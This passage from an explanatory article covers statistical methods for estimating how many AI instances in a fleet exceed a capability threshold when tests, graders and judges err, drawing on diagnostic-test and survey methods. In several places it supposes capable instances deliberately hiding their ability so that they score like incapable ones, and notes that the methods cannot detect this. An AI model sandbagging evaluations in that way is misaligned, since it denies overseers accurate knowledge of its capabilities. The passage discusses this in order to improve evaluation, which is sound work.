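With shares of 10% and 40%, *d* is 0.3, so the network test's J is 0.225 ÷ 0.3 = 0.75 and its false-positive rate is 12.5% − 0.75 × 10% = 5%. The other pair swaps the classes, so the network test would pass 5% of capable instances and 80% of incapable ones. Hui and Walter rule out such solutions by assuming that the test does better than chance.

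In general, *R* tests in *S* groups give *S* × (2ᴿ − 1) free counts for 2*R* + *S* unknowns. There are enough counts when

*S* ≥ *R* ÷ (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1)

One test is never enough, and two tests need two groups. Three tests can work in a single group, where they give seven free counts for seven unknowns. When the two numbers are equal, the evaluator has no spare counts to check the assumptions. Three tests in two groups give 14 free counts for eight unknowns, which leaves six spare.

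Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the tests' sensitivities were 96.6% and 96.9%. Bacterial cultures had confirmed the disease in 362 patients in the sanatorium study, and in those patients the sensitivities were 97.0% and 96.7%. The estimates agree well with these figures, but the comparison checks only the sensitivities.

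The method can need very large samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper on designing a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, found that with 50,000 samples from two groups, the method would estimate a sensitivity of 70% only to within about five percentage points.

### Do the assumptions hold for capability tests?

The model assumes that the true share of instances above the threshold differs between the two groups, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests err independently among instances with the same true status.

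Different true shares are the easiest to arrange. An evaluator can group instances by their owners' business or by how much training the instances have had. But the groups' true shares must differ substantially, because a small *d* magnifies random errors in the counts.

Grouping instances this way makes equal error rates less likely, because the training that makes one group more capable can also make its incapable members more likely to pass. Suppose the network test's specificity is 85% among the security instances instead of 95%. The model then estimates the true shares as 12% and 49% instead of 10% and 40%, and the puzzle test's sensitivity as 59% instead of 70%. These estimates fit the counts perfectly, so the error can't be detected from them.

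A grader's error rates can differ greatly between groups. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three language-model judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges' sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the agents' runs and 18% to 48% on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis and caution that length alone may not have caused the drop.

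The hardest assumption to defend is that the tests' errors are independent. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, although their own example used two skin tests. Two capability tests often share a scaffold (or harness), a pool of tasks or a grader. An instance whose adapter doesn't work with the scaffold fails both tests, and one that has memorised the task pool passes both.

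Shared false positives distort the estimates most when capable instances are rare. Suppose the true shares in two groups are 2% and 10%, and the network and puzzle tests share a lenient grader. Of the incapable instances that pass the network test, 60% also pass the puzzle test, instead of the 10% expected if the tests' errors were independent. The model counts many of these instances as capable and estimates shares of 7.2% and 14.7%. In the first group, the network test's raw share of 6.5% is closer to the true 2%. The model also overestimates the network test's specificity, at 99.2% instead of 95%.

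Shared false negatives can be impossible to detect. Suppose a quarter of the capable instances hide their ability and behave exactly like incapable ones on both tests. The counts in the table would then fit true shares of 13.3% and 53.3% as well as they fit 10% and 40%. The model estimates the share of instances that tend to pass, which isn't necessarily the share that are capable.

An evaluator can reduce the overlap between the tests' errors by using different scaffolds, tasks and graders. Pairing a behavioural test with a probe of the model's internal activations might reduce it further, since the two work in different ways.

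### Running the same test several times

An evaluator with only one test might run it several times and treat each run as a separate test. Suppose the evaluator runs the test from the running example three times on each instance and counts an instance as positive if any run is positive. If a capable instance had an independent 20% chance of failing each run, it would fail all three 0.8% of the time, so the sensitivity would be 99.2%.

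But suppose that 15% of capable instances fail every run, perhaps because they can't use the scaffold. The remaining 85% must then pass about 94% of the time to give a sensitivity of 80% per run. Nearly all of them pass at least once in three runs, so the sensitivity rises to about 85%, and more runs barely raise it.

If false positives are independent, going from one run to three lowers the specificity from 95% to 0.95³, or about 86%, so J falls from 0.75 to 0.71. An evaluator who assumed all errors were independent would expect J to rise to 0.85.

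Requiring two positive runs out of three works better here, with 84% sensitivity, 99.3% specificity and a J of 0.83. That gain also depends on false positives being random. If four fifths of them come from instances that always pass because they remember a leaked answer, specificity under this rule is only 96%. Repeated runs reduce random errors, such as an unlucky choice of approach, but not systematic ones. An evaluator who estimates a test's error rates from how often its runs disagree therefore misses the systematic errors.

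Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how large that part can be. Seven language models judged whether 250 answers matched a reference answer, ten times each under three different prompts. The effective number of independent runs is

effective runs = *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*]

where *N* is the number of runs and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs on the same item. On the part of the benchmark where half the answers were correct, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs is worth no more than two.

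Under a latent class model that assumed the judge's runs were independent, ten identical verdicts counted as strong evidence that the judge rarely erred. The model underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate contained the value that Zhang and Martinez calculated from human labels.

They then added the correlation to the model as another unknown. With five or more runs, the counts almost always determine a single answer in principle, but four runs may not be enough. For example, a true share of 50% with a false-positive rate of 15% and a correlation of 0.5 can produce the same counts over four runs as a true share of 25% with a false-positive rate of 38% and a correlation of 0.71.

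On the balanced part of the benchmark, the new model's intervals for the false-positive rate contained the true value about 90% of the time, but they were 53 points wide on average. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75 or more, the model still underestimated the errors. Revealing the true status of 10% of the items helped much more, reducing the average error in the estimated share from 12 points to 3 in settings where the judge did better than chance. Zhang and Martinez note that the way they chose those items exaggerates the gain.

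### Models that allow shared errors

Some latent class models add a term for each pair of tests that tend to err together. Others give each individual a hidden trait, such as the severity of an illness, that affects several tests at once. Both approaches add unknowns. With two tests in two groups, adding one term for the capable class and one for the incapable class raises the number of unknowns to eight, but there are only six counts. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that such data don't contain enough information for a unique estimate. Four tests in one group give 15 counts, but adding a term for every pair in each class would bring the unknowns to 21.

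The missing information has to come from more tests or groups, instances of known status, or knowledge of which tests share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using how the tests work to decide which are related, ideally before the analysis. For capability tests, this means listing the scaffolds, tasks and graders they share.

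Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, used simulations to find out how much it helps to know which pairs of tests share errors. A model given this information did much better than one that assumed independent errors. They also tried a model that included every pair and used priors to shrink unnecessary terms towards zero. It performed reasonably when the shared errors affected only one class, but often failed to converge when the pattern was more complicated.

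Even without this knowledge, allowing for shared errors may be a sensible default. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated studies of 500 people who took five tests, four of which could share errors. Models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased error rates and intervals with poor coverage. Allowing for dependence when there was none reduced precision only slightly. Another model treated the fifth test as perfect, although it detected only 65% of infections. That model underestimated the specificity of the other four by at least 10%, as happens when a reference standard misses true cases.

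Despite these problems, latent class models are well established in veterinary medicine. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* reports that the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends them for validating tests, but that the estimates depend on which model the analyst chooses.

### Latent class models for AI graders

AI researchers have applied these ideas mainly to classifiers and graders. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) uses the Hui–Walter method to estimate classifiers' error rates without labels. If there is only one population, the paper proposes using another statistical model to split it into the two groups that the method needs. But such a split could separate easy cases from hard ones, and the classifiers would then have different error rates in the two groups.

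Ameur and colleagues examined panels of three judges that grade the runs of AI agents. Three judges' verdicts are enough to identify an agent's success rate in a single group if the judges' errors are independent, but the errors weren't independent in the public data that the paper cites. In a simulated example with a true success rate of 52.5%, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. An evaluator can't tell from the three judges' verdicts how much dependence to allow for, and so needs other evidence, such as human labels.

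When errors were strongly related, the average error of the estimate without labels rose to 3.4 percentage points. Having people check a random 10% of runs kept the error below one point. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend random human checks as the default, with the judge panel as a supplementary analysis. For a capability test, the human checkers would need a better way of establishing capability than the tests, which may not exist.

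Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models from seven families was worth only about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and performed no better than its best member. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes this dependence to shared training data, architectures and prompt templates. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases where judges are likely to miss the same factual error and sends riskier approvals for checking against evidence.

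### Bounds on the true share

An evaluator who can't defend any of these models can still state limits on the test's error rates and report every true share that fits them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that without any limits, every true share is consistent with the data. An apparent share of 6.5% could occur at any true share, because the test might pass 6.5% of capable and incapable instances alike. Adding more tests doesn't help if nothing limits how their errors are related.

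Suppose the evaluator can defend a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity. The range of possible true shares is then:

- lowest true share = (apparent share + minimum specificity − 1) ÷ minimum specificity
- highest true share = apparent share ÷ minimum sensitivity

The share is lowest if the test catches every capable instance and passes as many incapable ones as the limit allows. If the formula gives a negative number, the lowest share is zero. The share is highest if the test passes no incapable instances and misses as many capable ones as allowed.

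If the evaluator can also defend maximum values, the range narrows. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the lowest share with the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, and the highest share with the opposite combination. For the running example's apparent share of 6.5%, the ranges are:

| Assumed limits | Possible true share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Sensitivity at least 50%, specificity at least 90% | 0% to 13% |
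| Sensitivity at least 70%, specificity at least 94% | 0.5% to 9.3% |
| Sensitivity 70% to 90%, specificity 94% to 97% | 0.6% to 5.2% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | 2% |

The evaluator can rule out a true share of zero only by showing that specificity is above 93.5%. These ranges also leave out random variation in the survey. With 1,000 instances, the 95% interval for the apparent share runs from about 5% to 8%, which widens the fourth range to between 0% and 7.5%.

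Chen and colleagues recommend setting the minimum sensitivity and specificity at the lower ends of their confidence intervals, using validation data separate from the survey. If a test correctly classifies 80 of 100 known positives and 190 of 200 known negatives, the one-sided 95% lower limits are about 72% for sensitivity and 92% for specificity, which give a range of 0% to 9% for the share. If up to half of the capable instances might hide their ability, a minimum sensitivity of 70% falls to 35%, and the highest share in the third row of the table doubles to about 19%.

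Using several tests can narrow the range even if their errors are related, because the true share must lie within every test's range. Suppose 11.2% of the same fleet passes the puzzle test, and the evaluator can defend a sensitivity of at least 60% and a specificity of at least 90%. The puzzle test's range is then 1.3% to 18.7%. Combining this with the range in the third row of the table leaves a range of 1.3% to 9.3%.

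This requires the evaluator to record each test's verdicts separately. Chen and colleagues used three language models to estimate the share of toxic responses in a set of 1,000, which experts had put at 65%. Using each model's measured sensitivity and specificity as minimums, they got a range from 49.7% to 70.7%. When they kept only the number of models that had called each response toxic, the range widened to between 34.8% and 73.1%. The narrower range came entirely from GPT-4, the most accurate of the three.

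The two groups from the Hui–Walter example can also be used to get bounds, even if the tests don't err independently. If the network test does better than chance and has the same error rates in both groups, the gap between the groups' apparent shares on that test is J times the gap between their true shares. Since J can't exceed 1, the true share must be at least 22.5 percentage points higher among the security instances than among the office instances.

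## Can the share be estimated without a pass-or-fail verdict for each instance?

A pass-or-fail verdict discards most of what a test records. If the pass mark is 10 of 20 tasks, an instance that solves 10 and one that solves 19 both pass. An evaluator can instead keep every score, estimate how much of the variation between scores is noise, use that to estimate how the true success rates are spread across the fleet, and calculate the share at or above the threshold.

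### Removing the noise from fleet B

An instance's score is its true success rate plus noise, because it attempts only 20 tasks. The two sources of variation add up:

variance of scores = variance of true success rates + average noise variance

For a single instance, the noise variance is its true rate × (1 − true rate) ÷ number of tasks. In fleet B this is 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20 = 0.012 for both groups. The evaluator doesn't know the true rates, but can estimate the average noise variance without bias by averaging score × (1 − score) across instances and dividing by (number of tasks − 1).

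The scores in fleet B have a variance of 0.0156, so noise accounts for about three quarters of it. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0036, a standard deviation of 6 percentage points around the average rate of 42%. The threshold of 50% is 8 points above that average, or 1.33 standard deviations. If the true rates follow a bell curve, 9% of them are above the threshold. The true share is 10%, and counting passes gives 31%.

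This calculation needs no known positives or negatives, so it avoids the mistake of applying fleet A's error rates to fleet B. However, it treats the long-run success rate on these tasks as the capability itself. If the threshold refers to something the tasks only indicate, such as what specialists could draw out in several weeks, the evaluator still needs a reference standard. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of a little under three points for 1,000 instances, mostly because the variance of the true rates is uncertain.

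### What the bell curve contributes

An average of 42% and a standard deviation of 6 points are compatible with any share from 0% to 36%. If half the instances had a rate of 36% and half had 48%, the average and standard deviation would match these figures, but no instance would reach the 50% threshold. They would also match if 36% of instances had a rate of exactly 50% and the rest had 37.5%. Assuming a bell curve gives an estimate of 9%. Fleet B consists of two groups and isn't bell-shaped, so this estimate is close to the truth partly by luck.

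The full set of scores gives some evidence about the shape of the distribution. A smooth curve with fleet B's average and spread predicts that about 8 of 1,000 instances will solve 15 or more tasks, but in fleet B about 14 would. The evaluator should plot the fitted curve's predicted scores beside the real ones.

The bell curve can do much worse. If 2% of a fleet has a true rate of 80% and the rest have 20%, counting passes gives 2.3%, but the bell curve gives 0.03%. The plot would reveal the mistake in this case, because about 20 instances would score around 16 while nearly all the others would score 8 or less.

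### The beta-binomial model

A bell curve also extends below 0% and above 100%, which success rates can't do. Most analysts therefore use a *beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 100% that can be humped, flat, lopsided or piled up at both ends. The *beta-binomial* model has two steps:

- true success rate ~ Beta(α, β)
- tasks solved ~ Binomial(number of tasks, true success rate)

The average rate is α ÷ (α + β), and the variance is average × (1 − average) ÷ (α + β + 1). A computer finds the α and β that make the observed scores most probable. Matching fleet B's average and variance gives α = 28 and β ≈ 38.7, which again puts about 9% of instances above the threshold.

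*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted the beta-binomial model to results from 16 code-writing models on 99 problems, letting the success rate vary across problems, to predict the share of problems a model would solve on all five of its runs. Predictions that treated all problems as equally hard were off by about 34 percentage points. The beta-binomial predictions were off by 2.3 points with two runs per problem and by 1.5 points with three.

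*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) is the closest study to a fleet. It estimated how a model's accuracy varies between prompt templates, using a mixture of up to four beta curves and a criterion, BIC, that adds a curve only if it improves the fit enough. With 300 graded answers from the MMLU benchmark, the estimated distribution of accuracy was on average 3.7 points from the real one, compared with 8.5 for a rival model. However, BIC tends to select few curves. It selected a single curve every time the team fitted 3,600 science questions with five attempts each, and it would usually do the same for 1,000 instances from fleet B, which has two groups.

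Tironi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in difficulty that all the units share. This can make the estimate badly wrong when every instance attempts the same tasks. Suppose 10 of the 20 tasks are easy and 10 are hard. The weaker instances in fleet B solve 70% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, and the stronger instances solve 90% and 30%. Their average rates are still 40% and 60%, but the noise variance falls to 0.0075, because results on very easy or very hard tasks are more predictable. The scores then have a variance of 0.0111. An evaluator who subtracts about 0.012 for noise gets a negative variance for the true rates and would conclude that every instance has the same rate of 42%, which is below the threshold.

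One solution is to draw a new random set of tasks for each instance from a large pool, which makes the binomial noise formula correct. Another is to split the tasks into two halves of matching difficulty and score each half separately. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so the covariance between the two scores estimates the variance of the true rates, here 0.0036.

### Usual diets

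Nutritionists have a similar problem when they estimate how many people usually get too little of a vitamin. Surveys typically ask what people ate in the past 24 hours. *Estimation of Total Usual Dietary Intakes of Pregnant Women* explains that these answers are relatively unbiased for that day but can't reliably show what a person usually eats, because intake varies so much from day to day.

Suppose people need 50 units of a vitamin a day. Their usual intakes average 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and each person's intake varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20. About 16% of people usually get too little. Counting the people below 50 on a single day gives 33%, and averaging two days for each person still gives 28%.

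The US National Cancer Institute's method corrects for this in four steps:

1. Transform the recorded intakes so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
2. Separate the variation between people from the variation between one person's days.
3. Simulate usual intakes from the variation between people and transform them back to the original units.
4. Count the proportion below the requirement.

*Illustration of the Importance of Adjustment for within- and between-Person Variability* applied this method to children aged 1 to 9. A single day's recall substantially overestimated the risk of deficiency for vitamins A, B12, C, D and E. It also overestimated the risk of excess, though by less. Noise causes both errors by pushing people past the limits at either end. The nutrients with the most overestimated risks came largely from foods the children ate only occasionally.

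Only some people need to be surveyed twice. For Mexico's 2012 survey, *Estimating usual intakes mainly affects the micronutrient distribution* used repeat dietary recalls from 178 randomly selected people in each age group to correct the results for the larger sample. An evaluator could similarly give a second set of tasks to a random subset of instances.

### Pupils above a proficiency level

PISA, an international school assessment, has to estimate the distribution of ability from a limited number of answers per pupil. *Discriminatory Climate and School Adjustment in Ethnically Minoritized Adolescents and Majority Adolescents* describes the method. Analysts first fit a model of ability across the whole population, using pupils' answers and background information. The model gives each pupil a probability distribution over abilities, and the analysts draw ten values from it at random, called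 *plausible values*. To estimate the share above a proficiency level, they calculate it ten times, once with each set of draws, and average the results.

Random draws replace best guesses because a best guess moves an uncertain score towards the average, which makes the best guesses less spread out than the true abilities. Suppose pupils' abilities have an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 50, and the proficiency level starts at 600. The table compares the methods for these pupils and for fleet B, using bell curves for both.

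| Method | Pupils at 600 or above | Fleet B at 50% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Count raw scores | 18.6% | 31% |
| Count best guesses | 13.2% | 0.5% |
| Count plausible values | 15.9% | 9% |
| **Truth** | **15.9%** | **10%** |

Fleet B's scores are so noisy that when an instance solves 15 of the 20 tasks, the best guess for its true success rate is just below 50%. Plausible values restore the missing spread, but they classify individual instances poorly. The bell curve gives this instance a 47% chance of being above the threshold, but the real chance is about 87%, because nearly all instances that score this high belong to the capable group.

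In *What can we learn from Plausible Values?*, Marsman, Maris and colleagues (2016) prove that the distribution of plausible values steadily converges to the true distribution of ability as the test gets longer. *Revisiting educational assumptions* warns that using only one plausible value per pupil can understate the uncertainty.

### Recovering the spread without assuming its shape

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an example with coins. Suppose someone flips each of many coins twice, and about a quarter of the coins land on each of the four possible sequences. Nearly all the coins must then be fair, because a mixture of biased coins would give more double heads and double tails. The combined results reveal a lot about the whole collection, even though two flips reveal almost nothing about any single coin.

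An evaluator can use pairs of results to estimate the average *squared* success rate, which is the chance that an instance solves both of two random tasks. Triples give the average cube, and so on. These averages are the *moments* of the distribution of success rates. With 20 tasks per instance, an evaluator can learn at most the first 20 moments. Two fleets that share those 20 moments have the same expected distribution of scores, even if their shares above the threshold differ.

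Tian and colleagues measure the error of an estimated distribution by how far, on average, its success rates would have to move to match the true ones. If *t* is the number of tasks per instance:

- With raw scores, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*. Testing more instances can't remove it.
- With the best method and enough instances, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*.
- No method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4*t*) for every possible fleet, which is 1.25 percentage points for 20 tasks.

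Quadrupling the number of tasks therefore halves the error of raw scores but can cut the best method's error to a quarter if there are enough instances. But the guarantee contains a second term that grows like 3ᵗ, where t is the number of tasks, and shrinks only with the square root of the number of instances. For 20 tasks, no realistic fleet is large enough to make this term small.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies a simpler method, which chooses the distribution that makes the observed scores most probable. Once *t* exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of instances, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*t* × log of the number of instances). Ignoring constants, its error is smaller than that of raw scores by a factor of about 2.6 for 1,000 instances and 3.7 for a million, so extra tasks help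 much more than extra instances. With 20 tasks, the proof applies only to fleets of several hundred thousand instances or more, although Vinayak and colleagues conjecture that the result holds more widely.

These results concern the error over the whole distribution, and the error at one threshold can be much larger. If an estimate puts 10% of a fleet at a success rate of 51% when the true rate is 49%, and is otherwise exact, the average error is 0.2 points, but the share above 50% is wrong by 10 points.

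The method can still work well in practice. Tian and colleagues estimated how the chance of a late departure varied across 25,156 flights, using at most 10 records per flight. Their estimate closely matched the distribution calculated from the full data, which had at least 50 records per flight.

Confidence intervals can be very wide without an assumption about the shape of the distribution of success rates. In *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples*, Basu, Brill and Yekutieli (2023) simulated 80 units with 20 trials each. Using the true success rates, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 40% of the units had a rate of 47% or less. With only the success counts, that limit rose from 47% to 72%, and an adjustment lowered it only to 67%.

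Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, builds intervals that achieve their stated coverage for any set of success rates. Ye considers the share of success rates above 50% one of the easier quantities to estimate with a moderate number of trials, but the paper's result on interval width is not useful for a sharp threshold.

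Ye's simulations also show how uncertainty grows when generalising from a sample to a fleet. The simulations used 1,000 problems to estimate a smoothed version of the share of problems that a model can ever solve. With 32 attempts per problem, the median interval was 15 percentage points wide for the tested problems and 25 points wide for the population they represented. With 128 attempts, the widths were 6 and 15 points.

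Even wide bounds can be useful. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) analysed an experiment that sent four job applications to each employer. Four responses can't prove that a particular employer discriminates, but the combined responses showed that at least 13% of employers did.

### Using raw readings from known cases

Evaluators who have known positives and negatives can also use their raw scores instead of converting them into error rates. Bouman, Riou and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests*, did this with antibody readings. Their model describes how likely each reading is in the survey:

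probability of a reading = true share × its probability among known cases + (1 − true share) × its probability among known uninfected people

The estimate is the value of the true share that makes the full set of readings most probable. A reading far above the usual cutoff counts as stronger evidence than one just above it.

Bouman and colleagues simulated surveys of 10,000 people with true shares of 1%, 4% and 8%, using 5,000 known cases and 5,000 uninfected people for validation. The Rogan–Gladen estimator was right on average, but its estimates varied more at low shares and with inaccurate tests, and some were negative. The mixture model's estimates varied less and were never negative. More validation data reduced the number of survey participants needed for a reliable estimate. For one fairly accurate test and a true share of 8%, that number fell from 3,000 with 750 cases and 750 uninfected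 people for validation to 1,000 with 2,500 of each.

Capability, unlike infection, comes in degrees, so the scores of known positives depend on how far above the threshold they are. If an evaluator used fleet A's scores as the known cases for fleet B, this model would estimate a share of about 20%. That is more accurate than the 31% from Rogan–Gladen with fleet A's error rates, but still twice the true share.

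Bouman and colleagues' method can detect some mismatches of this kind. When a fifth of the infections were of a type missing from the validation data, the ordinary model underestimated the total. Adding a group with an unknown average reading to the model removed the bias. They recommend always testing whether such a group improves the fit. The model separates the groups better when their readings differ more.

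### Errors that remain

All of these methods remove random noise, but an error that affects every task or every instance looks like a real difference in ability. In fleet B, if a weak prompt lowers every instance's success rate by 5 points, the bell-curve estimate falls from 9% to 1.5%. If two of the 20 tasks have leaked and every instance solves them, the estimate rises to about 27%. Tasks that are easier or harder than the skill they represent also shift the estimate, and testing more instances doesn't correct these errors.

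Pupils who guess quickly instead of trying create a problem in school tests similar to weak elicitation. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026) caution in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* that apparent differences in ability may partly reflect motivation. Even Bouman and colleagues' extra group can't reveal AI instances that deliberately score like incapable ones.

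Rare capabilities are also difficult to estimate, because the answer depends on the far end of the fitted curve, where there are few data. Suppose 2% of a fleet has a true rate of 55% and the rest have 40%. The difference between the groups adds only about 0.0004 to a noise variance of 0.012, which is less than the standard error of that extra variance with 1,000 instances, about 0.0006. The scores therefore look like those of a fleet with no capable instances. Even if the evaluator knew the spread exactly, a bell curve would put only about two instances in a million above the threshold. Longer tests help more than larger samples. With 200 tasks per instance, the standard deviation of the noise would fall from 11 points to 3.5, and most of the capable instances would score clearly above the rest.

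## Does a rise in the corrected share show that capability grew?

Suppose the true share in the running example doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, and an evaluator tests 1,000 instances at the start and another 1,000 at the end. The raw share rises only from 6.5% to 8.0%. With the right error rates, the corrected share rises from 2% to 4%. But if the error rates changed during the year and the evaluator still uses the old ones, the corrected share can rise when the true share hasn't, or stay flat while the true share grows.

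### Two rounds with the same error rates

If the error rates are the same in both rounds, subtracting one round from the other removes the false-positive rate, as it did for two models corrected with shared error rates:

true change = apparent change ÷ J

The corrected rise here is 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2 points. *Challenges in the case-based surveillance of infectious diseases* describes false positives as a constant that raises every point in a series of test results. This constant distorts the ratio between two rounds but not the difference.

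Mistakes in the validation study largely cancel too. If the true specificity is 95% but the study put it at 96%, the corrected shares are 3.3% and 5.3%. Both are wrong, but the change is still 2.0 points. Fiedler derived a variance formula for comparing two models with shared error rates, and it adapts to two rounds that sample different instances:

variance of the change = (both survey parts) ÷ J² + apparent change² × [sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ known positives + specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ known negatives] ÷ J⁴

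With 1,000 instances surveyed per round and a validation study of 100 known positives and 200 known negatives, the standard error of the change is about 1.5 points. Almost all of this comes from the limited size of the survey, whereas uncertainty about the specificity alone contributed 2.0 points to the standard error for a single round. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1 to 5 points, so the evaluator can't distinguish a doubling from no change. Surveying about 4,800 instances per round would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

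Testing the same 1,000 instances in both rounds would lower the standard error to between 0.5 and 1.4 points, depending on how often an instance repeats its errors. But those instances may remember the tasks, and a sample drawn a year ago contains none of the instances deployed since.

The error cancels only because it is constant. *Relating Recent Infection Prevalence to Incidence with a Sub-population of Non-progressors* (2008) discusses a method for estimating new HIV infections that multiplies its error term by a count of people, which can differ between surveys. The paper warns that estimates from different dates are not comparable unless researchers know the error fairly accurately.

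### Trends that come from the test

An evaluator who corrects the second round with the first round's error rates is borrowing them, just like one who uses one model's rates for another. The table gives the results for the running example, where the corrected share in the first round was 2%.

| What changed between the rounds | True share in round 2 | Raw share in round 2 | Corrected with the old rates |
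|---|---|---|---|
| True share doubled | 4% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Specificity fell from 95% to 94% | 2% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Specificity fell from 95% to 93.5% | 2% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Sensitivity rose from 80% to 100% | 2% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| True share doubled, but sensitivity fell from 80% to 50% | 4% | 6.8% | 2.4% |

A drop of 1.5 points in specificity produces the same rise in the corrected share as a doubling of the true share. When capable instances are rare, a rise in sensitivity creates little false growth, but a fall in sensitivity can hide most of the real growth.

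Repeating the validation study with 200 new known negatives would usually miss a drop of this size, just as it could miss a small gap between two groups. Using two separate validation studies also raises the standard error of the change in the share from 1.5 to 3.2 points, because the validation uncertainty no longer cancels.

### Why a capability test's error rates move

Instances with memory can learn the test. If 1% of the incapable instances pass because they kept notes from the first round, specificity falls from 95% to about 94%, which raises the corrected share to 3.3%. Leaked tasks, like those in SWE-bench Verified, have the same effect on newer models. Because published answers remain available, specificity will tend to fall until the evaluator replaces the tasks.

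Better elicitation raises the test's sensitivity, which can increase the corrected share even if no more instances are capable. Suppose an evaluator measured a sensitivity of 50% for an early version of the test, and better prompts later raised it to 80%. If the evaluator still corrects with the 50% figure, an unchanged true share of 2% comes out as 3.3%.

Evaluators also replace the language models that grade the results. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals, using fixed prompts and settings:

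- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 specially chosen proposals, but by only 0.11 on a broader set, where the interval included zero.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each one.

If the scores of capable and incapable instances each follow a bell curve, shifting both up by just 0.3 standard deviations at a fixed pass mark lowers the running example's specificity from 95% to 91% and raises the corrected share from 2% to about 7%. A stronger model isn't always a better grader. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive graders on four data sets and found a robust gain over the previous grader only in the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next.

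The error rates can change even if the test stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for what happens when a fixed grader agrees less with human evaluators because the cases it grades have changed. In a fleet, this could happen as instances improve without reaching the threshold. On the 20-task test described earlier, with a pass mark of 10, an instance that solves 30% of such tasks in the long run passes 5% of the time, and one that solves 35% passes 12% of the time. If all the incapable instances improved from 30% to 35%, the corrected share would rise from 2% to about 11%. The fleet's average ability would have grown, but no more instances would be above the 50% threshold than before.

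### Fading antibodies in Manaus

Manaus, a Brazilian city of more than two million people, had a severe COVID-19 epidemic that peaked in early May 2020. *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* (Buss, Prete and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many residents had caught the virus by measuring antibodies in donated blood every month. The test gave only one false positive in 821 donations from before the epidemic. But antibodies fade, and among people with mild illness the test's sensitivity was 84.5% soon after the illness and 80.4% in samples taken 50 to 131 days after symptoms began.

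After adjustment for age and sex, 44.1% of donors tested positive in June and 21.7% in October. Correcting for fixed error rates raised these figures to 52.5% and 25.8%. The corrected figures can't both be right, because the share of people who have ever caught a virus can't halve in four months.

Buss and colleagues therefore modelled fading antibodies, assuming that a positive person's chance of turning negative declined exponentially with each month after recovery. They had no direct measurement of the rate in blood donors, so they chose the rate that implied the fewest new infections in July and August without letting the total fall. The corrected share became 66.2% in July and 76.0% in October (interval 66.6% to 97.9%). They urged caution about these figures, as did the experts in Amigo's article *Study Estimates 76 Percent of Brazilian City Exposed to SARS-CoV-2*.

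In January 2021, a second large wave hit Manaus, which was surprising if three quarters of residents had already had the virus. A new variant and fading immunity could explain it, but so could an estimate that was too high. Kadelka, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Antibody Waning in Cumulative Incidence Estimation From Sequential Serosurveys*, calculated how fast antibodies fade from repeated samples of people who had recovered, and got 47.6% for October, with an interval from 43.5% to 53.5%. They estimated that 46% of positive people turn negative within six months, compared with 81% in the earlier model. The estimates imply very different sensitivities for the October survey:

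| Correction | Share infected by October | Sensitivity this implies in October |
|---|---|---|
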